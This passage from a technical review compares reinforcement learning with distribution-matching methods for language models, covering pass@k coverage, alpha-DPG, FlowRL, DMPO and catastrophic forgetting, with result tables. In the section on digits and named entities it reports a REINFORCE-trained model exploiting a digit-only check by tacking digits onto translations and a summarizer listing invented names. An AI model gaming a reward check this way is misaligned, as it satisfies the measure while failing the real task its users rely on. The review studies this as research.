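| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51.3% |

The trained model is nearly twice as accurate as the base model on one attempt, but the base model solves nearly twice as many problems when each model gets 256 attempts per problem. Many papers call accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) "precision" and the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts (pass@k at a large k) "coverage".

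### Do base models solve more problems than their trained versions?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) reports this reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained with GRPO. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by nearly 30 points at first but also fell behind as k increased.

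Yue and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits the trained model's ability. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, did add new solutions.

Guessing is a poor explanation for the base models' success over many attempts. A program that checks only the final answer accepts lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions that each model had solved. On the GSM8K benchmark, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution must pass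 every unit test.

The claim that the base model sets a limit is harder to defend. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the base model could in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct answer, so the limit only makes sense for a stated number of attempts. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of 0.3%, and raising that rate to 80% through training would be a large practical gain.

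Other researchers view this kind of training more favorably. Kruszewski and colleagues note that the report on DeepSeek-R1 credits it with exploring new solutions. Their experiments in Lean support both views. The base model overtook the GRPO-trained model at k = 16, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. But training also produced proofs of a few theorems that the base model had failed to prove in 256 attempts.

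Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might change the result. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their findings don't establish a limit for later training runs.

### A dial between the two divergences

If training on rewards narrows a model, distribution matching might keep more of the base model's solutions. Kruszewski and colleagues test this with α-DPG, a version of DPG with an adjustable divergence. The target is the filtered base model, separately for each problem. The pseudo-reward is

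min( (p(y) / πθ(y))^(1−α) − 1, M )

where α runs from 0 to just below 1, and M is a cap, which they set to 10. At α = 0 this is DPG's signal, which minimizes forward KL. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches reverse KL. The exponent approaches zero, so the power is close to 1 for any correct answer and remains 0 for a wrong one. The method then becomes almost the same as REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward.

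The narrow toy model from earlier, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, shows the transition. The table gives the signals with their average subtracted.

| α | Signal for A | Signal for B | Signal for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | +1.67 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | +0.70 | −0.94 |
| 0.9 | +0.03 | +0.16 | −0.94 |
| 0.999 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

At α = 0.9, the signals multiplied by the answers' probabilities raise the logits of A and B at almost the same rate, so the odds of A against B hardly change. At lower α, B recovers relative to A. At α = 0.999, the odds of A against B grow about as fast as under REINFORCE.

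A theorem in the paper explains why. If the model is correct with probability c, its divergence from the target splits into a term for errors and a term for imbalance among correct answers:

D_α = (1 − c^α) / (α(1 − α)) + c^α × D_α(correct answers only)

For the narrow toy model at α = 0, errors contribute 0.05 and the imbalance between A and B contributes 0.17. At α = 0.999, errors contribute about 50 and the imbalance 0.13. The filtered base model is still the optimum, but training puts almost no pressure on the model to restore B until errors are nearly gone.

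Without the cap M, training is unstable when α is 0.5 or less. This is puzzling, because Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z from the same four answers they train on. With that estimate, no ratio p/πθ can exceed 4, so a cap of 10 should rarely apply.

### Proving theorems in Lean

The experiments started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues took about 10,000 solvable problems from Lean Workbook and held out 200 for testing. Lean served as the verifier. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 proofs, four for each of 128 problems.

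The experiments compared α-DPG with seven other methods. Four of them, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and GPG, are policy-gradient methods that differ mainly in their baselines and were run without a KL penalty. The other three are meant to preserve diversity. One adds a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) to GRPO, one gives extra reward for correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability, and one optimizes pass@k directly.

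They sampled 256 proofs for each of the 200 test problems, so pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one valid proof. The last column is the entropy of the model's choice of premises, the lemmas and earlier theorems that a proof uses.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
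| GRPO, credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| ReMax | 69.6% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% | 2.45 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 2.69 |
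| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

No setting is best on both measures. Coverage is highest at α = 0.25, but pass@1 there is about 8 points below GRPO's, while the setting with the highest pass@1, α = 0.997, has coverage 5 points below the best. Kruszewski and colleagues describe the results as a Pareto frontier, meaning that improving one measure lowers the other. Compared with the base model, however, α = 0.25 improves both.

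The base model solved 173 of the 200 test problems at least once. After training at α = 0.999, the model solved 6 new problems but no longer solved 16 of the original 173. The base model had solved nearly all of those 16 in fewer than 20% of its attempts. But 67 other problems became easy, meaning that at least 80% of attempts succeeded. Training at α = 0.25 added 7 problems and lost only 3, but made only 26 easy.

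The GRPO-trained model's proofs also used a narrower range of premises and tactics (commands that simplify a goal). In the most extreme example, the model wrote 16 identical proofs of one theorem. Methods whose proofs used a wider range of premises generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

The differences in coverage are small in absolute terms. Each test problem counts for half a percentage point, so α = 0.25 beats the base model by four problems, which could easily be chance. A theorem that the model proves once in 256 attempts on average would go unproved in 37% of tests with 256 attempts. The 15-problem gap between α = 0.25 and GRPO is more convincing.

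α-DPG also does not clearly beat the diversity-preserving versions of GRPO at a similar point on the frontier. With extra credit for unlikely proofs, GRPO reached 67.7% accuracy on one attempt and 86.0% coverage over many, almost the same as α-DPG at α = 0.9. The comparison also includes 13 values of α but only one strong KL penalty. Trying many values of β, the weight of that penalty, would show whether an ordinary KL penalty could produce the same frontier. The clearest advantage of α-DPG is that changing one setting, α, moves the model along the frontier.

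Kruszewski and colleagues attribute GRPO's loss of diversity to reverse KL, but that doesn't quite fit the GRPO run in the table, which had no KL penalty and therefore no unique target. They leave open whether α changes the best distribution the model can represent or only the path training takes. They suggest starting at a low α and raising it gradually to see whether the model keeps its early coverage. The results so far cover only this task and base model.

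### FlowRL: a broad target and reverse KL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *FlowRL*, apply the GFlowNet approach to long reasoning. Their target is proportional to

π0(y) e^(15 r(y))

where r is the reward, normalized within the group as in GRPO. This is the target of a KL penalty with strength 1/15. Unlike MARA, it keeps the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers.

Zhu and colleagues contrast FlowRL with reward maximization, but FlowRL minimizes reverse KL, so its objective is closer to that of GRPO with a KL penalty than the contrast suggests.

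In practice, the method also divides log-probabilities by the answer's length, which changes the target. For two 1,000-token answers whose rewards differ by one standard deviation, the original target is a log-probability gap of 15, relative to the base model. After the division, the loss is zero only if the gap is 15 per token, or 15,000 in total. No trained model would get near this, so when rewards are unequal, the method pushes toward the better answer throughout training.

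The results are nonetheless good. In the table, the mathematics columns show accuracy averaged over six benchmarks, and the last two columns are for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

| Method | Math, 7B model | Math, 32B model | Code, one attempt | Code, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 52.3% |
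| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 56.3% |

The 10-point gain over GRPO in FlowRL's abstract is for the larger model, and the smaller one gained 3 points. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the smaller model scored lower with FlowRL (54.5%) than with GRPO (64.5%).

Most of these numbers measure accuracy on a single attempt. The exception is pass@16 on code, where every method in the table, including GRPO, beat the starting model. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show a reversal on this benchmark, so we can infer little from this result about coverage at k = 256.

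Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of answers to AIME problems. FlowRL scored 2.28, PPO 1.31 and GRPO 1.23. However, the ratings covered both correct and wrong answers, and FlowRL's accuracy on these problems was between 11% and 24%. Its higher score may therefore mostly reflect variety among wrong answers, which doesn't help solve problems.

Part of FlowRL's accuracy also comes from reweighting samples that an older copy of the model generated. Without this correction, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. Other groups have had less success with FlowRL, including on the grid task where it settled on one of four peaks.

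### DMPO: matching within a group

Li and colleagues presented distribution-matching policy optimization, or DMPO, at the ICML conference in 2026. For each group of sampled answers, the target share of answer i is

e^(r_i/τ) / Σ e^(r_j/τ)

where the sum runs over the group, and τ, a temperature, is around 1. The base model doesn't appear in this target, so equally rewarded answers should get equal shares. DMPO adds the mismatch between these shares and the model's own to the ordinary GRPO loss.

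Li and colleagues present this as an approximation to forward KL, but the program minimizes squared error. Squared error behaves like KL divergence only when the two distributions are already close. The method also computes the model's shares from the average log-probability per token. Suppose two 400-token answers have rewards of 1.1 and 0.1, and τ is 1. The target shares are 73% and 27%. The model matches them when its average log-probabilities differ by 1 per token, which makes the better answer e^400 times as likely as the other. The paper's statement that the model would sample answers in proportion to e^(r/τ) is therefore wrong for whole answers. The method exerts mode-covering pressure only between answers with similar rewards.

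The main test was NP-Bench, a set of ten optimization problems such as finding a short route through many cities. Valid solutions are often easy to find but the best ones are hard, so Li and colleagues report two measures. The success rate is the share of solutions that are valid. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero.

On the text version, DMPO reached a quality ratio of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, DMPO reached 43.1%, FlowRL 38.9% and GRPO 38.4%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%. Zhu and colleagues, using different base models and training data, found that FlowRL scored higher than GRPO.

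Li and colleagues take the better solutions as a sign that DMPO keeps exploring after GRPO has settled. That is plausible, but the main results don't include pass@k or the number of different solutions, and DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training. GRPO's answers shrank to fewer than 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed at about 400, so some of the gain could come from avoiding this shortening.

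On the image version, distribution matching improved on GRPO's quality ratio only when Li and colleagues combined the two objectives. Without the GRPO loss, the ratio was 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO's 38.4%.

### Moral reasoning, where reward maximization won

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* that distribution matching had no advantage on moral questions. They had expected it to do well because these questions seem to allow many defensible answers.

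Zhang and colleagues used MoReBench, which scores an answer against criteria that people wrote for each dilemma, such as whether it considers everyone affected. One part contains everyday dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer meets, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. Using GPT-5 to judge every training sample would have cost too much, so they trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate its judgments. The small model's judgments matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the everyday dilemmas and 69% on the theory questions.

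The table shows the average score of a single answer, where 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
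| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO, the GRPO variant without a KL penalty, came first in all four columns. FlowRL was usually second and always beat GRPO and PPO. In every column, DAPO beat GRPO by more than it beat FlowRL, so the details of the reward-maximizing method mattered more here than the choice between reward maximization and distribution matching.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how the reward is distributed across possible answers. They took 500 high-scoring answers per question and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while answers to moral questions formed one. If the good answers are all similar, a method can concentrate on them without missing other kinds of good answers.

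In one of their dilemmas, a fashion blogger receives a badly made dress from a brand and can gain career opportunities by praising it. The six answers, two each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++, all discussed the same two options and proposed much the same compromise, which was to publish an honest but constructive review and contact the brand privately.

The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't test it. An average score gives no credit for variety, so reward maximization would have the advantage on this measure whether moral answers formed one cluster or many. The paper also reports results over eight answers, but it averages them instead of taking the best or counting distinct ones.

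The scoring criteria may also cause some of the clustering. If answers must mention the same stakeholders, risks and recommendations to score well, high-scoring answers will resemble each other, even if people would accept very different ones. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the current way of constructing rewards. FlowRL, the only distribution-matching method they tested, minimizes reverse KL, so the study doesn't show how DPG or α-DPG would perform.

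### When one attempt is all that matters

Concentrating probability on a few answers does little harm when the user will see only one and wants it to be right. A program that sends a payment, for example, can't try 256 times and keep the best result.

Extra attempts are also much less useful without a verifier. If 3 of 256 answers to a problem are correct, pass@256 counts the problem as solved, but a user who can't check the answers wouldn't know which three to trust. A majority vote would probably pick a wrong answer. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to measure what a model can solve given many attempts, and don't present it as a measure of practical usefulness.

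In Lean, where proofs are checked automatically, the choice between α = 0.25 and GRPO depends on the number of attempts per theorem. With one attempt, α = 0.25 proves about 8 fewer theorems in every hundred than GRPO, but with 256 attempts it proves 7 or 8 more. It catches up with GRPO by 16 attempts at the latest, because the base model has caught up by then and α = 0.25 stays ahead of the base model throughout.

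## What the model keeps: capabilities outside the reward

"No catastrophic forgetting" can mean that a trained model stays close to the base model on the prompts it trained on. It can also mean that the model keeps abilities it needs for other prompts, such as writing French after training on English mathematics. Most of the evidence for distribution matching concerns closeness on the training prompts, and a model can stay close on those prompts but still lose other abilities.

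### Why closeness on the training prompts isn't enough

When a model answers prompts, the divergence in its training objective is an average over the training prompts only:

average over training prompts x of KL( πθ(· | x) || π0(· | x) )

A model trained on mathematics could match the filtered base model on every mathematics problem and still answer every French question with gibberish. The KL penalty is averaged over only the training prompts, so it would be the same if the model's French were intact. Replacing the penalty with a target distribution doesn't help, because developers define the target only for those prompts.

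Whether training on mathematics harms a model's French depends on the parameters that both kinds of prompt share. The coupling that Huang and colleagues measure determines how much training on one output changes the probability of another, even when the outputs answer different prompts. If a mathematics answer and a French answer have a coupling of zero, a small training step on the first doesn't change the probability of the second. Otherwise that probability drifts, and no term in the objective corrects it. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that KL penalties can't guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge, because developers compute them on the current task.

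Models that write without a prompt, like those of Khalifa and colleagues, have a milder version of the problem. Their divergence from the base model covers every text, but rare texts contribute little to it. If one text in a thousand is French, a model that never writes French but is otherwise unchanged has a divergence of only −log 0.999 ≈ 0.001.

### Digits, named entities and Python

The main early evidence that distribution matching avoids forgetting comes from experiments with conditional DPG, a version that uses a separate target for each prompt. Korbak and colleagues compared it with REINFORCE on a 0/1 reward and with Ziegler and colleagues' KL-penalized method.

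In the first task, the pretrained model T5-small translated English sentences from the European Parliament into French. A translation was acceptable if, for every number word in the English sentence, the matching digit appeared somewhere in the French. The base model normally translates "two" as "deux", so only 0.6% of its translations were acceptable. Conditional DPG raised this to about 70% with almost no loss of BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A small loss was unavoidable because the human translations also spell out their numbers.

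The check tests only for the digit, and the model trained with REINFORCE learned to exploit this by adding digits to the end of every translation. Its BLEU score collapsed, and in most of the printed samples the output switches from French to digits after a few words.

Conditional DPG also followed the constraint literally. For power plants, "one planned in Morocco and one in Turkey", it wrote "1 planifiée au Maroc, 1 en Turquie", which is odd French but still a translation.

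The penalty alone can't explain why the penalized model barely changed. If every sentence had a 0.6% base rate of meeting the constraint, the optimal model at the initial β of 0.2 would meet it 47% of the time, and the program lowers β whenever the divergence is below 6. Training must have stopped far short of the optimum, so this run is weak evidence about KL penalties in general.

The second task was to summarize news articles, again with T5-small. Each summary had to name at least four entities, such as people, places or organizations, that all appeared in the article. With conditional DPG, the summaries named more entities, a larger share of them came from the article, and more of them also appeared in the human-written summaries. Overlap with the human-written summaries also rose, although training never used them. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the base model had been naming too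 few correct entities. REINFORCE produced long lists of names, many of them irrelevant or invented, and the overlap fell. The penalized model again stayed close to the base model.

In the third task, GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, wrote the body of a Python function from its name and arguments. One constraint required the function to compile, and another required it to follow Python's official style guide. Conditional DPG raised the share of functions that compiled from about 40% to about 65% under the first constraint and reduced style violations under the second. Its functions stayed about as long and complex as the original model's. The model trained with REINFORCE wrote shorter functions, which have less room for mistakes, and the penalized model wrote simple, highly repetitive ones.

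Korbak and colleagues also tested a version of DPG that uses one normalizing constant for all prompts. It did much worse on summaries than the version with a separate constant for each prompt, but nearly as well on code, where base rates vary less between prompts.

All these measurements come from the task the model had just trained on. They show that conditional DPG can satisfy a constraint without ruining the rest of the translation, summary or program, but not whether the model kept unrelated skills. The translation and summarization experiments both started from T5-small, so it would have been easy to test whether the digit-writing translation model could still summarize, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

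### The alignment tax

Developers had already seen models lose unrelated skills in early RLHF, and they called this loss the alignment tax. To counter it when training InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI mixed the reinforcement-learning updates with ordinary next-word prediction on pretraining text, a remedy that Phan and colleagues describe briefly. Pretraining text covers many subjects that the reinforcement-learning prompts leave out, so this directly trains abilities that a KL penalty on those prompts doesn't protect.

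### Reinforcement learning against imitation

More recent experiments do test unrelated skills, but they mostly compare reward maximization with supervised fine-tuning on examples from other sources, not with distribution matching.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. The supervised runs imitated correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and forgetting.

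Scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly level as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell under supervised fine-tuning. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain in the new skill came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks. OpenVLA, a robot-control model, showed the same pattern when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. Using a larger model didn't remove the trade-off, since supervised fine-tuning on chemistry caused substantial forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

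Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Retaining by Doing*, with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks, which were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the number puzzle Countdown. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. In the supervised runs, the models were trained to imitate correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the trained task and "drop" is the average loss on the others, both in percentage points, so a negative drop is an improvement.

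| Model and method | IFEval: gain | IFEval: drop | MMLU: gain | MMLU: drop | Countdown: gain | Countdown: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
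| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training on Countdown also harmed the Llama model's conversational ability. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the model won 41.6% of comparisons before training, none after supervised training, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

The KL penalty didn't cause the difference. GRPO in the table uses β = 0.05, but without the penalty it reached a similar balance of gain and drop in every case except the Llama models on IFEval.

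Both groups instead credit on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the model as it trains. GRPO also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two factors separately. A version of REINFORCE that learns only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, an offline method that contrasts correct and incorrect answers from other sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

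### How a narrower model can keep its other skills

These results can be consistent with the evidence that reward maximization makes models less varied. A model can become much narrower on one kind of prompt and still be fairly close to the base model there, as long as it settles on answers the base model already favored.

We can illustrate this by adding a fourth answer, D, to the toy example. D is correct but has a base probability of only 0.001, taken from C's share. It might be a stronger model's preferred proof. The table compares three models that each give the wrong answer 1% of the time. One keeps the base model's balance among correct answers, one has narrowed to A, as models tend to under reward maximization, and one has learned to imitate D.

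| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | KL(model \|\| base) | KL(base \|\| model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the balance | 0.593, 0.395, 0.01, 0.002 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Narrowed to A | 0.979, 0.01, 0.01, 0.001 | 1.09 | 2.20 |
| Imitates D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 6.57 | 3.56 |

The second and third models are about equally narrow, so they would score nearly the same on measures of variety, but the one that imitates D has moved much farther from the base model.

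Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance predicts forgetting. Their measure is the last column of the table, KL(base || model), averaged over prompts from the new task. They call it forward KL, although its first argument is the base model, not a target distribution. They studied it in an image classifier small enough to train fully hundreds of times. They first trained the network to recognize handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone, accepting any label with the right parity, such as any even label for a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

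A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a proof that policy gradients end at the always-correct model closest to the base model. In the toy example, that would be the filtered base model. But the proof assumes that each training step fits the model almost completely to its own correct answers. Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller, and with the toy model's softmax they lead toward always answering A. The proof therefore doesn't rule out narrowing. The weaker property of staying fairly close to the base model is enough for their explanation of forgetting.

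The benchmarks mostly score one answer per question, so they wouldn't detect a loss of variety on the old tasks.

### Does this count against forward KL?

Chen and colleagues argue that practical language models keep more of their existing capabilities under the reverse KL of penalized reinforcement learning than under the forward KL that supervised fine-tuning minimizes. This contradicts the usual expectation.

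A mixture of two bell curves can illustrate forgetting, with an old curve for existing knowledge and a new one for the task to be learned. When the model is a single bell curve, it forgets slightly less under forward KL. By the time it has learned 90% of the new curve, measured by overlap, its overlap with the old curve has fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model has two bell curves, it can move one to the new task and leave the other in place. Under reverse KL it does this with almost no forgetting, while under forward KL the old overlap falls by 0.12. The model also starts to forget under reverse KL if the new task is far from anything it already does.

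In this simulation, however, the samples for forward KL come only from the new curve, so keeping the old curve doesn't improve the fit. This setup reasonably represents supervised training on a new dataset, but not distribution matching toward a target that includes the old knowledge. Forward KL to the full mixture would penalize the model for losing the old curve.

The parity experiment provides more direct evidence that the choice of target matters. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed ideal labels by finding, for each image, the always-correct distribution closest to the base model, which is the base model filtered to keep only correct answers. Ordinary supervised training on labels drawn from this distribution, which minimizes forward KL, caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The best result in that experiment therefore came from a form of distribution matching with DPG's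 usual target.

The same approach did badly in real language models. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from each starting model, kept the correct ones, and trained on them for two epochs, so the target was again the filtered base model. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on the other tasks with this approach and 0.3 with GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points with this approach and 0.5 with GRPO.

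The Llama model can't have been close to its target, because its KL(base || model) on MMLU was about 39. A model that kept the balance among correct answers and made every wrong answer a million times rarer would have a divergence below log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Overfitting to a small, fixed set of answers plausibly explains why the model ended up so far from the target. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task.

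When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of each epoch and trained on the correct ones, the Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. They still used the supervised loss, so reverse KL isn't necessary for good retention.

DPG minimizes forward KL but takes its samples from the model being trained or a recent copy of it, so the poor results of supervised fine-tuning are weak evidence against DPG. Those results do undermine the argument that forward KL protects old skills simply because it covers more modes. If on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting, DPG and GRPO both have it, and DPG's remaining advantage would be more varied outputs on the training prompts.

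### Exceptions and disagreements

Several later papers support this comparison. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family before and after further reinforcement learning and found negligible loss of instruction following. A literature review in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reports that on-policy training can reduce forgetting even without a reward. In one such method, a copy of the model is given a demonstration and supervises the outputs of the model being trained.

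Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do worse than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3-14B model trained to imitate the larger Qwen3-32B beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside the training data. A Gemma model trained to imitate the same Qwen teacher forgot much more. The paper attributes the difference to how compatible the student and teacher are. This fits the toy example, where imitating an answer that the base model rarely gives moves the model much farther. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also concludes that supervised fine-tuning can generalize as well as reinforcement learning if it has enough data from an appropriate source.

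Divergence and forgetting are less closely linked than the parity experiment suggests. Their correlation across Chen and colleagues' models, tasks and methods was 0.52. On MMLU, the small Llama model diverged more after imitating the 70-billion-parameter model than after training on its own answers (48 against 39), yet it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skills, even though its output distribution was farther from the base model's. It also preserved more of the network's internal structure. Of the attention heads that the base model used for the science questions, about 68% were still in use after reinforcement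 learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

This is only a partial counterexample. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' rule is about divergence on the new task. The reinforcement-learning run also started from the supervised model, so some of its advantage may come from recovering skills that the supervised stage had damaged.

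Penalizing divergence may not reduce forgetting, even where divergence predicts it. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a reverse KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions, then tested the model on five unrelated benchmarks. A weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged. A stronger one could slow learning of the new task without restoring the old skills. The penalty applied only to the training examples, so it had no direct effect on the prompts where the forgetting occurred.

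### Long runs without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can also erase most of a skill if it runs long enough on a sufficiently different task. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University trained Qwen3 models on mathematics for 200 steps and then on general conversation for 600 to 800 steps, using GRPO with a reward model and no KL penalty. Average mathematics scores fell by 91% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 40% for the 1.7-billion model and 20% for the 4-billion model.

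Chen and colleagues' runs lasted only about 190 to 310 updates, judging by their batch sizes. The conversation runs also differed in using a learned reward instead of a verifier, and the mathematics training before them may have produced a fragile skill. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that on-policy data alone doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier skills.

The researchers then tried to protect the mathematics skill directly. During the conversation stage, they penalized divergence from the model saved after mathematics training. They applied this penalty to up to 512 of the old mathematics prompts and not to the conversation prompts. Forward KL treats the earlier model, or only its correct answers, as a target distribution for the old prompts.

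The table shows how much mathematical ability the model kept under each method. A score of 100 is its level before the conversation stage, and 0 is its level after that stage with no penalty.

| Divergence on the old prompts | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Reverse KL, correct answers only | 48 | 5 | 4 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 | 73 | 45 |
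| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 | 73 | 43 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

Forward KL kept more than reverse KL at every size. With forward KL, the models also learned 93% to 104% as much about conversation as they did without a penalty. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, reverse KL kept more. The results differ because the samples for forward KL here come from the skill that the researchers want to preserve.

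The comparison between forward and reverse KL has weaknesses. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL, and reused these values for the other models. The two penalties therefore pulled on the model very differently. At 4 billion parameters, reverse KL left the model much worse at mathematics than no penalty did. A correctly computed pull toward the old model shouldn't have that effect, so this looks more like a training failure than a general property of reverse KL. The scale also magnifies differences at that size because there was less loss to recover.

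CoKL, the paper's own method, compares only the relative probabilities of correct answers:

KL( π_old(· | correct) || πθ(· | correct) )

An ordinary KL penalty also pulls the model back toward the old model's mistakes. In the toy example with β = 0.5, the optimum still gives the wrong answer 12% of the time under reverse KL and 19% under KL(π0 || πθ). CoKL does not have this problem, because a model can eliminate C without changing the balance between A and B.

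But CoKL's objective, taken literally, wouldn't prevent forgetting. A model that was wrong 99% of the time would incur no penalty if its few correct answers kept their old proportions. The practical version has an accidental safeguard. When none of the model's eight answers to an old prompt is correct, the program can't estimate part of the formula and trains on the old model's correct answers instead. This happened for 16% of the groups of eight answers with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3% with the 4-billion-parameter model.

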